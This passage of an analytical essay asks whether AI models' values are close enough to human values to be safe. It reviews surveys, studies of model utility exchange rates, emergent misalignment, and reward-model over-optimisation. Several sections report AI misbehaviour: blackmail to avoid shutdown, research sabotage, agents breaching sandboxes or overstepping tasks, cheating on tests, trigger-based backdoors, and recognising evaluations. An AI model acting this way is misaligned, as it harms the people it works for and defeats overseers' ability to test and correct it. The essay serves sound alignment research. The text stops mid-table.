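Katja Grace makes the case for this benchmark in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that people would probably still disagree somewhat however long they reflected, so "human values" would be a region of possible values, not a single point. Letting an AI with values inside that region decide the long-run future then seems no worse, in expectation, than letting other people decide it. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on arbitrary details of how they reflected, so a slightly misaligned AI could have values that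 the same person would have reached by reflecting differently.

On this view, even if developers can't align an AI perfectly, the result won't necessarily be a disaster. Grace says nobody knows how close is close enough. She expects the gap to be small when developers train a system to have human-like goals, unless the system is only pretending to share them. If people also learn many of their values from examples, a machine's learning errors may be about as large as the differences between people. She also finds it hard to describe a slight difference that would be catastrophic, and asks whether it would really be a disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or valued satisfaction a little more relative to joy.

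Whether a model is "no worse in expectation" depends on who would otherwise decide. In the study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, the models' replies cluster in the secular, self-expressive part of the human range. A religious traditionalist might reasonably expect worse decisions from such a model than from a person picked at random.

One stranger deciding everything is also an unlikely alternative to an AI deciding everything. Grace acknowledges that people who expected some share in the future could lose a great deal, though she thinks it isn't obvious that they would. Suppose 100 people each care only about their own projects, and the value each gets is the square root of their share of the world's resources. An equal split gives everyone 0.1, where 1 is the most a person could get. A lottery for total control gives everyone an expected value of 0.01. A reader of Carlsmith's essay *An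 even deeper atheism* gave a simpler example, in which everyone wants tasty food and nobody minds if others starve. Each person's ideal future would be terrible for the rest, but they could all agree to build a machine that feeds everyone.

### Are most people paperclip maximisers to each other?

Carlsmith asks why the fragility argument should apply only to machines. The extremal Goodhart reasoning behind it sets no minimum on how much two value systems must differ before they diverge under extreme optimization. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse value systems under which Yudkowsky's future of one endlessly repeated experience, or of feelings that correspond to nothing real, would be acceptable. If they still endorsed those values on reflection, Yudkowsky's argument would seem to put them in the same class as a machine that wants paperclips.

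Carlsmith's sharpest example compares two moral theories. Classical utilitarians want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, while strict negative utilitarians want only the least suffering. Both groups have the same kind of bodies and brains, and they often share similar styles of thinking and even the same blogging communities. With enough power, though, classical utilitarians would aim for bliss and negative utilitarians for nothingness. These invented figures show how the two groups can agree at first.

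| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present | 60 | 40 | 20 | −40 |
| The present with less disease | 70 | 20 | 50 | −20 |
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vast happiness, a little suffering | 1,000,000 | 100 | 999,900 | −100 |
| Slightly less happiness, no suffering | 999,000 | 0 | 999,000 | 0 |

Both groups want less disease, so a survey about health policy would not distinguish them. Given all five options, a classical maximiser picks the fourth, which is worse than the present by the negative standard. A negative maximiser is indifferent between the third and the fifth, so it might well leave the universe empty.

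In the fifth future, the classical side would lose less than 0.1% of its best score and the negative side would lose nothing. The two groups could therefore settle their disagreement with very little loss if they had to bargain, but a classical maximiser with complete control would have no reason to accept even that. The conflict is as severe as Carlsmith suggests only when one side decides alone.

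Agreeing on a moral theory might not be enough either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, points out that two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or other structure produce it most efficiently. Carlsmith imagines them splitting into factions that each want to fill the universe with a slightly different kind of optimal pleasure. He then applies the same reasoning to a single person, whose values might shift a little after a book, a love affair or indigestion. If you took the argument far enough, you would trust nobody but yourself at this exact moment. Carlsmith thinks the premises push towards this view, though he doesn't hold it himself or attribute it to Yudkowsky.

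*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, raises a similar objection about our descendants. It argues that if nobody can predict what a trained or evolved mind will want in new circumstances, nobody can predict what future humans will want either, since their culture will also change them. A reply posted below the review compares values to an engine. Most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but a knowledgeable designer can change the design and still have a working engine.

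The reply gives a good reason to treat deliberate change differently from drift. It applies less well to the differences that already exist between people, since nobody designed those. Language models are somewhere in between, because developers steer the changes but can't see very well what they are changing.

### What follows if people fail the test?

If differences as large as those between people are enough to ruin a strongly optimised future, human-like survey answers would not be reassuring, even if they revealed a model's values exactly. But then giving complete control to almost any other person would also be a disaster. The survey argument requires differences of that size to be tolerable. In that case, the sensitivity claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's talk of value falling off rapidly suggests, and a system that really held values within the human range might do fairly well.

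Yudkowsky could accept it and still expect disaster. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says the 2025 book does not rely heavily on the old fragility thesis because current technology is too crude to produce "that kind of close miss". He is more worried about a system whose goals look roughly right in training but lead to very different results outside it. A stranger's values could then be tolerable and a model's disastrous, even if the stranger and the model gave the same survey answers. Defending this position requires explaining what people share that models lack.

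### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

One proposal is that human disagreements would mostly disappear on reflection. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* gives a biological reason to expect people to have much in common. Complex mental machinery depends on many genes, and a gene that works only alongside another gives little advantage until the other is common. Each part therefore tends to become nearly universal before the next evolves. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* replies that minor adaptations can spread much faster and still have powerful effects. Even people with identical machinery could disagree, because the same way of reasoning can lead to different conclusions from different starting beliefs.

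Forethought accepts that many moral disagreements are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and very capable AI advisers could help settle that. But the essay doubts that better information would produce full agreement. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between them could grow as they do more. Similarly, two walkers who leave the same spot in directions one degree apart are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

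The comparison assumes that reflection has no common destination. If reflection is more like walking downhill into a valley, people who set off in different directions could end up in the same place. There is little evidence for either picture, because nobody has reflected for nearly that long. People might also choose not to act on their conclusions. In one of Forethought's examples, you suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you would no longer spend money on a birthday present for your partner, but you would probably buy the present anyway.

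As countries industrialise and then grow richer, their people's answers to the World Values Survey tend to become more secular and more self-expressive, which is where models' answers cluster. An optimist could see this as convergence, with models already giving the answers that everyone else is moving towards. Forethought suggests other explanations for the trend, including historical accident, the economic success of liberal societies, and pressure to conform for the sake of trade and peace. None of these would have to continue if human labour lost its economic value.

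Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should follow people's extrapolated wishes allows for those wishes to differ. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the machine would act only where most people's wishes coincided. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while disagreeing about much else. *Coherent extrapolated volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that where reflection could lead to several outcomes, the machine should keep the options open.

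Convergence on the same values would help explain why people are safer than machines only if it required a human starting point. If any careful thinker would reach those values, a machine would too, and its initial errors would matter much less. If a human starting point is required, we would need to know whether a model starts out like us in the relevant ways, and a survey may not measure those.

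### The same answer for different reasons

People share a great deal that questionnaires don't cover, such as having bodies that get hurt, growing up dependent on others, and needing food, sleep and company. Carlsmith agrees that AIs differ psychologically from people much more than people differ from one another, and he sees this as a possible answer to his own challenge. But he doesn't think anyone has shown that the similarities between people are enough to stop their values from diverging under strong optimisation.

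Respondents can give the same answer for different reasons. Forethought uses the example of health. Some people think a good life consists of pleasant experiences and others think it consists of getting what one wants, but both groups value health because it helps with nearly everything. If technology could optimise lives much further, the first group might move towards undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second group would see as a loss. Social pressure can also produce agreement. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

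A questionnaire position is more informative about a person than about a model if the causes behind it go together more reliably in people. Suppose a score for valuing health is the average of two concerns, avoiding pain and being able to carry out one's plans, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new drug then abolishes pain but leaves people unable to do much, so the second concern decides whether someone objects. If the correlation between the two concerns is r, the typical error in predicting the second from the score is:

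error = √((1 − r) / 2)

If the correlation r between the two concerns is 0.9 in people, because illness usually threatens both, the typical error is 0.22. If the concerns were unrelated in a population of systems, the typical error would be 0.71. Our prediction for a system would then be about three times as uncertain as our prediction for a person with identical scores.

Models may not be that different, because they learned from people who had both concerns. Rozen and colleagues' results suggest that models have learned which values go together in people, but they don't suggest that the same connections would guide the models' own choices in a case like the drug.

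People's concern for one another may also keep their values from diverging. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that part of what each person wants is for other people to get what they want. If that concern survived reflection, a powerful person's ideal future would include much of what others value, even if their tastes differed. A model might have the same concern for people, but high ratings for kindness would not show whether it did.

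The human range may also overstate how much people differ. A third reader argued that moral theories are often rationalisations of more basic instincts. People disagree strongly about whether it is right to endanger one life to save ten, but they might act much more alike if they regularly had to make such decisions. If so, a model could match people's stated views and still lack the instincts that make them act alike.

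### Are human disagreements small everywhere?

Another reply to Grace is that a model's values could differ from a person's in a different way than people's values differ from each other. People might disagree only modestly about any outcome, so that the 2e bound limits the damage. A model's values might instead be nearly perfect in familiar cases but badly wrong in a few unfamiliar ones. For example, people with very different politics would all be horrified by faked sensor readings, but a system that had learned to value good readings would not reject them.

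This is probably right about faked readings, but some human disagreements are large. Classical and negative utilitarians disagree enormously about whether an empty universe would be a tragedy. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, a page Grace wrote with two colleagues, describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With far more power, each might build a future that the other would regard as a catastrophe. AI Impacts therefore treats AI that empowers particular people as a danger in its own right.

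A better distinction between a person and a model may be that we know where many of the large human disagreements are. For example, one question about the empty universe would identify a negative utilitarian. Nobody has a comparable list of questions for a model, and its worst errors could be in cases that no one has thought to ask about.

### What people do with power

We can't tell from history whether a person's values would survive strong optimisation, because no one has been able to rearrange the whole future to fit their values. Even dictators have depended on soldiers and officials, faced rivals, and eventually died. Carlsmith points out that the way we live together now relies heavily on never having to find out what each of us would do without such limits. Decent behaviour under those limits is weak evidence about how people or machines would behave without them.

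Billionaires' giving provides a little evidence about what people do as their options grow. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their combined wealth after inflation, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those potential earnings. This does not support the idea that people satisfy their selfish wants first and then spend mostly on others, though even billionaires are still very far from having everything they could want.

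The person who ended up with complete control would probably also be atypical. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that people willing to seize power are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and that sadism and revenge are more likely in humans than in AIs. A ruler who already had everything might have less reason to mistreat people, and most people value ordinary things such as love, friendship and games. Future AIs, by contrast, could have a much wider spread of values, and if one seized power, part of its training must already have failed. The essay tentatively concludes that a human takeover would be worse. Whether or not that is right, the human range includes some very cruel people, so having values within that range doesn't guarantee a good future.

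Carlsmith himself thinks that "tons of humans" would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, both in not killing everyone and in making the future a good place to live, though he doesn't try to prove it. If he is right, the extremal argument fails for at least some real differences in values, and why it fails matters a great deal for AI. If small errors do little harm in values with many parts, a model that had learned most of those parts might be tolerable too. If people would do well because they care about one another, or because they share needs that come with having a body, a model would have to have acquired something equivalent from text and training.

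## How human-like are models' choices in unfamiliar and high-stakes cases?

If a model has absorbed the values people share, and not just the opinions they give pollsters, it should also choose as people do in cases that no survey covers. Nobody can test the extreme case, a system that arranges the whole future, but researchers have tested models on unusual questions, forced trade-offs between lives, and simulated jobs in which a model could gain by doing harm. The stranger the case, the less often researchers have also given it to people for comparison.

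### Choosing between whole lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of about 2,900 Americans the same pairs of life stories. Each few-paragraph story covers someone's work, family, friendships, hobbies, income and death. The researchers made 21,270 different pairs from 28 templates by randomly varying the person's income, age at death (60 to 90) and year of death, and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health. People chose the life they would prefer for themselves, while the model was told to answer as a person would, either immediately or after reasoning.

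The model could not have copied the human results, because the researchers collected its answers before publishing them.

| | People | GPT-5.4, answering immediately | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with another person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with own choice when asked again | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Weight on a longer life relative to income (people = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

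When a stranger chooses between two lives, GPT-5.4's answer predicts the choice better than another person's answer does, partly because people's answers are noisy. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time, and that on a typical pair a fifth of them truly prefer the less popular life. Even a model that always picked the life the majority prefers would therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.39 with an individual's answers. GPT-5.4 matched the majority's preference on an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first.

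This study also compares the model with individual people, which most of the survey comparisons don't do. The model's choices fall well within the human range and are more typical than most people's. But when it answered immediately, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

The clearest difference between the models' values and people's is the weight on a longer life. Whether such an error matters under optimisation depends on what else the system values. In an invented example, a person cares equally about the logarithms of income and length of life, while a system puts 2.3 times as much weight on length of life as on income. If the system divides a budget between the two, it spends about 70% on longevity instead of the person's preferred 50%. For the person, this is as bad as an 8% cut to the budget.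 So a large error in a weight can be fairly harmless when the system leaves nothing out and each good has diminishing returns. This counts a little against the sensitivity claim, but only for errors of this kind. All the stories describe recognisable lives, and none covers the futures that worry Yudkowsky.

GPT-5.4 answered as an American, so its choices in the study show what information the model has about people and do not bear on the adoption claim. Abdel Haq and colleagues claim only that such answers provide information about human preferences.

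### Moral dilemmas

The Moral Machine experiment collected decisions from people around the world about dilemmas facing self-driving cars. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kazuhiro Takemoto found in 2024 that larger models' preferences agree closely with the pooled human answers but are much stronger. Where people are divided, the models' choices are nearly deterministic. A single person might be just as decisive, so the models could still fall within the range of individuals. Their decisiveness would matter more if one model made the decisions for everyone, because if 60% of people favour a rule and the model applies it every time, the other 40% never get their way.

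*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' judgements of moral dilemmas with the average answers of a nationally representative sample of US adults. Most models gave more weight than the average American to the moral concerns that liberals emphasise, and less to those that conservatives emphasise. One suggested reason is that dilemmas about loyalty often set it against honesty, which developers train models to value. More capable models were further from the human average, but I would treat that trend as tentative because the comparison uses few questions and few answers per model.

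This trend may be compatible with the life-story study, in which OpenAI's larger models matched people better than its smallest ones, because that study asked models to answer as people would. A more capable model could be better at predicting people's answers while its own stated judgements became less like theirs. We would expect roughly this pattern if the adoption claim were true, but also if developers had deliberately trained models to be more honest than the average person. Neither dilemma study shows what a model would do if the decision were real.

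### Trading lives for lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that a direct question might not reveal. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome, so that:

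P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the gap into a probability. If one set of utilities predicts nearly all the choices, the choices are coherent. The fit improved with model size. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

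The result that drew the most attention was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked the model about this ratio. It comes from a second calculation, in which the researchers fitted a curve for each country to the utility of saving N people there:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here *a* measures how much the model's choices respond to the number of people, and *b* measures how much it favours the country. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e^(gap in *b* / *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and a gap of 1.15, the rate is about 10. Halving the gap reduces the rate to about 3.2, while halving *a* instead raises it to about 100. A mild preference between countries can therefore produce a shocking ratio if the model's choices respond only weakly to the number of people.

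GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American when measured by the same method. A later rerun with newer models produced racial ratios that were just as troubling. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that a white person's life was worth an eighth of a black person's. GPT-5 treated most racial groups nearly equally but valued white lives at about a twentieth of the others. Grok 4 Fast came close to treating the groups equally.

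Critics doubted that the models understood the question as a choice about who lives, since "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" could mean "Which piece of news would you rather hear?" When one critic reran part of the experiment with wording that said the people in the option not chosen would die, the preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. The study's first author replied that several other phrasings had given similar results. He also argued that hypothetical preferences matter in themselves, since we would worry about someone who said they hated people from a certain country even without evidence that they would hurt anyone.

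Later experiments support the critics on the size of the ratios but not on the overall ranking. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make such choices while supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the settings was 2.47 times the smallest. In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. In three of the other four settings, it did so for no region.

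The preferences also have little effect on the quality of a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told models that good writing would bring about an outcome they had ranked high or one they had ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%. This adds to the gap between stated values and actions already seen in ordinary tasks.

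None of these exchange-rate studies gave people the same choices. They are mostly relevant to the adoption claim, because they test whether a model has preferences that its direct answers don't reveal. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing some nationalities above others when asked directly, so an opinion survey could miss this preference. The evidence that a model would act on it is weak.

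The ratios are less informative about the sensitivity claim. On the fitted curves, saving more people is better in every country, so a system that could save everyone would do so. Unequal weights cause harm when lives compete for the same resources. That would be a grave injustice, but it is a different failure from a future in which nothing of value is left.

### Would people look consistent on the same task?

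People might not do better on these tests. The life-story study gives a rough way to estimate how often people's answers would form cycles. Suppose a person has a firm ranking of three outcomes but answers each question at random 30% of the time. They then give the answer that fits their ranking 85% of the time, and about 13% of their triples form a cycle, compared with 25% for pure guessing. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%, so a person would probably look much less coherent than those models. The estimate may overstate how often people's answers form cycles, because choosing between two full lives is harder than choosing between a parrot and a nuclear war.

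Models do worse on more demanding tests. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. Improving an outcome should not make a model less likely to choose it over an alternative. The researchers tested this for each outcome against each of 30 alternatives, and a model passed a check if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of these checks without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%.

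These figures are less bad than they sound, because a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If dips are independent, a model with a 92% chance of avoiding one at each of the six steps passes only about 60% of the checks (0.92⁶). Ajayi and colleagues had no human participants, so we don't know how often people would pass.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing models with humans in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation, such as physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. The model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the violations in 36 of 60 sets of questions, but only eight sets did when each choice had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies,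 in 26 of 30 comparisons.

If the 21 choices among seven items were random, they would fit a single ranking only about 0.24% of the time, so 36 sets out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Some of this consistency may come from a tendency to choose the first option, which would also help explain why reversing the order mattered so much.

Earlier research found that people's moral choices fit a ranking. Researchers usually establish this by pooling answers over many questions, because they can't directly measure how likely a person is to give each answer. When Wasson and colleagues pooled the models' answers the same way, four of the five models also fit a ranking, and they ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people do. Wasson and colleagues call this ranking an artefact of averaging, because for three of the four models it matched none of the individual sets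 of answers. That warning is fair, but it also applies to the human results. The models also answered without reasoning, and reasoning improved consistency in the study by Ajayi and colleagues.

Consistency matters here because a system with no stable preferences has no single goal to optimise. But consistent preferences aren't necessarily good, since a paperclip maximiser would pass all of these tests.

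### Training that spreads

We could assess the adoption claim more easily if we knew how training on one kind of case changes behaviour in others. Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that it can change behaviour far more than intended. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selection of open questions unrelated to code, the trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class.

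The control suggests that the model generalized from the apparent intention behind the code. This fits Marks and colleagues' idea that post-training selects a character, because someone who secretly sabotages a user's program is probably malicious in other ways. OpenAI describes later research in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior led to harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research.

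Emergent misalignment bears on adoption rather than on the sensitivity claim, because its large effect came from a small change in training, not a small error in values. It also gives some support to surveys, since the bad training changed the model's answers to open questions and a survey could have detected that. A survey would be less likely to detect the problem in another version the researchers trained, which misbehaved only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt.

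Good behaviour can spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, a model working as an email agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Across three such tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

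The researchers first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and to about 1% with more examples. They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. These conversations produced the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model trained on them also did better than the others on a separate, broader audit.

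This finding complicates a sharp distinction between knowing and caring. Giving good moral advice seems to demonstrate knowledge, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reviews research in which people already rate models' moral advice above that of professional ethicists. Yet practice in giving such advice changed what the model did when it had a goal to protect. If this holds generally, human-like answers and decent conduct have more of a common cause than sceptics of surveys allow.

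Other results in the study are less encouraging. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After some of the training, models also gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe.

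In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose most obvious method generalised poorly and who had to search for ones that did better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that two models given identical alignment training ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave, so good behaviour on the training examples did not determine which values a model would carry into new cases.

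The transfer in *Teaching Claude Why* is also narrower than it may seem. Advising a worried user and deciding whether to blackmail Kyle are very different tasks, but human writing repeatedly condemns blackmail, so the moral point is familiar. In the disputed cases, human writing offers no settled answer. None of these training studies had a human baseline, so they can show that a model improved but not that it became as trustworthy as a person.

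### Agents with something to gain

Tests of models as agents come closest to the high-stakes cases, because the model takes actions instead of choosing from a list. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Four models released in 2025 worked as research assistants in a fictional AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage.

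Newer models have also improved on some measures. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A fall that large suggests developers can correct a specific fault once they have found it. But 3% is still high for an agent that works constantly. If each of 100 tasks carried an independent 3.1% risk, the chance of at least one breach would be about 96%, though real tasks may offer such opportunities much less often than the test did.

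Agents have also overstepped outside simulations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs of a hacking test, agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. In another test, which was accidentally impossible to pass, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the systems that hosted the test. The institute counts this as cheating. The cheating may have come more from a learned drive to score well than from hostility to people, but a survey about honesty would not have predicted it.

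No agent test had a human baseline. Some employees would blackmail an executive to keep their jobs, or use a password they had found to finish a task on time, but we don't know how many. A model that occasionally did these things might therefore still be within the human range, though that would not reassure many people if the system had far more power than an employee. The tests are relevant to the adoption claim because they show whether a model acts on the values it expresses when another goal conflicts with them. They don't test the sensitivity claim, because nobody let the agents optimise anything on a large scale.

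### When the model suspects a test

Good results in such tests are weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises findings in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a system that can both deceive and recognise tests could look harmless during testing and act differently once in use.

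Suppose a model behaved well in all of 1,000 test runs but mentioned in 960 of them that it might be in a test. If all the runs counted, they would give 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such cases. If only the other 40 counted, the limit would rise to about 7%. Excluding the 960 runs is too strict, because the model may have mentioned a test without believing it was in one, and a model with good values would behave well either way. But the model may also have suspected a test in some of the 40 runs without writing it down, so even the 7% limit could be too low.

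Test awareness also complicates the hopeful result in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had built the models in those experiments before it published the blackmail scenario, so their training data could not have included reports of it. They might still have treated the story as contrived. One reader suggested that the training might have made the model treat the scene more often as an alignment test and less often as a far-fetched role-play. The improvement on the broader audit doesn't rule this out, because an audit is also a test.

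The people in the life-story study also knew they were taking part in research, but nobody discards their answers for that reason, since they had little to gain by misleading the researchers. A system with hidden aims would have a strong reason to behave well while developers were deciding whether to release it, so its good behavior under observation would be weaker evidence than a volunteer's.

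## What happens when outcomes are optimised against learned human preferences?

Yudkowsky's best-known examples of fragile value, such as the mind without boredom, each leave out one thing. Grace compares this to a child drawing a face from memory and forgetting the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom in the same way, but a system that learns from data rarely makes that kind of mistake. She points to a website of computer-generated portraits of people who don't exist. Hardly any have misshapen features, though she once saw a face made of neon green goo. If a machine learned her values as well as machines have learned faces, she thinks it could plausibly carry them out better than she does.

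The usual reply is that the website shows only that a system can produce typical faces. A powerful system trying to bring about the best possible future would search for a future that is far from typical. A closer comparison is the image that a face detector scores highest out of all possible images, which does not look like a face.

### Sampling and maximising

A program that generates portraits works by sampling. It has learned roughly how common different kinds of face are, and it mostly produces common ones. If it wrongly assigns a strange image a small probability, that image will appear only occasionally.

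A program that maximises a score, such as a detector's confidence that an image shows a face, looks for whatever scores highest. One method starts with random pixels, calculates whether making each one slightly brighter or darker would raise the score, adjusts them all a little in that direction, and repeats this many times. With an ordinary detector, the resulting image can score higher than any photograph and still look like nothing recognisable. The detector learned from real pictures, so nothing in its training corrected its scores for patterns like this one.

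Even for a colour picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, the search has more than 10^72,000 possible patterns to choose from. A detector could be wrong about a tiny fraction of them and still leave many errors for the search to find, as in the million-outcome example.

The reply correctly identifies what Grace's comparison leaves out. But it assumes that scores for human preferences go wrong in the same way as face detectors when outcomes are optimised against them. Researchers can test this assumption.

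### How researchers measure over-optimisation

Many developers train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and the network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. If the difference is three points, they should prefer A about 95% of the time. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model is therefore a machine-learned proxy for human preferences, as Grace imagines.

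Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimises hard against such a proxy. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers replaced them with those of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. They then optimised against the proxies using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, a language model generates n answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

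With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen answers and the model's usual ones, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the answers. The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh them. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with n, the decline can be gradual. If the peak came at the best of 32 answers, all the gains would be gone at the best of about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

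Errors that follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality would not produce this fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are usually better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers that are far too long. The harmful pattern of errors therefore occurs in at least one real kind of learned preference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The rise and fall remained after correcting for length.

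Some details favour Grace. Answers improved before they got worse. Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy's errors any faster. Best-of-n is also a fairly safe way to optimise because, like a quantilizer, it makes any given answer at most n times as likely as before.

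The experiment could also understate the problem, because it replaces people with a gold model and counts that model's judgements as the truth. Gao and colleagues note that people's own judgements can fail to reflect what they want, as when a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. The experiment can't measure this kind of error.

### Do more data and larger models delay the fall?

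In the 2022 experiments, the constant β shrank steadily as proxies grew, so the fall came later. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

But the gains from more data come slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used each proxy to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score each proxy reached before any decline grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

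They also derived a theoretical limit of the same form:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K is the optimisation budget, meaning how far the optimised system may move from the original. With p set to 1 for simplicity and a budget large enough not to matter, the limit grows like this:

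| Comparisons | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
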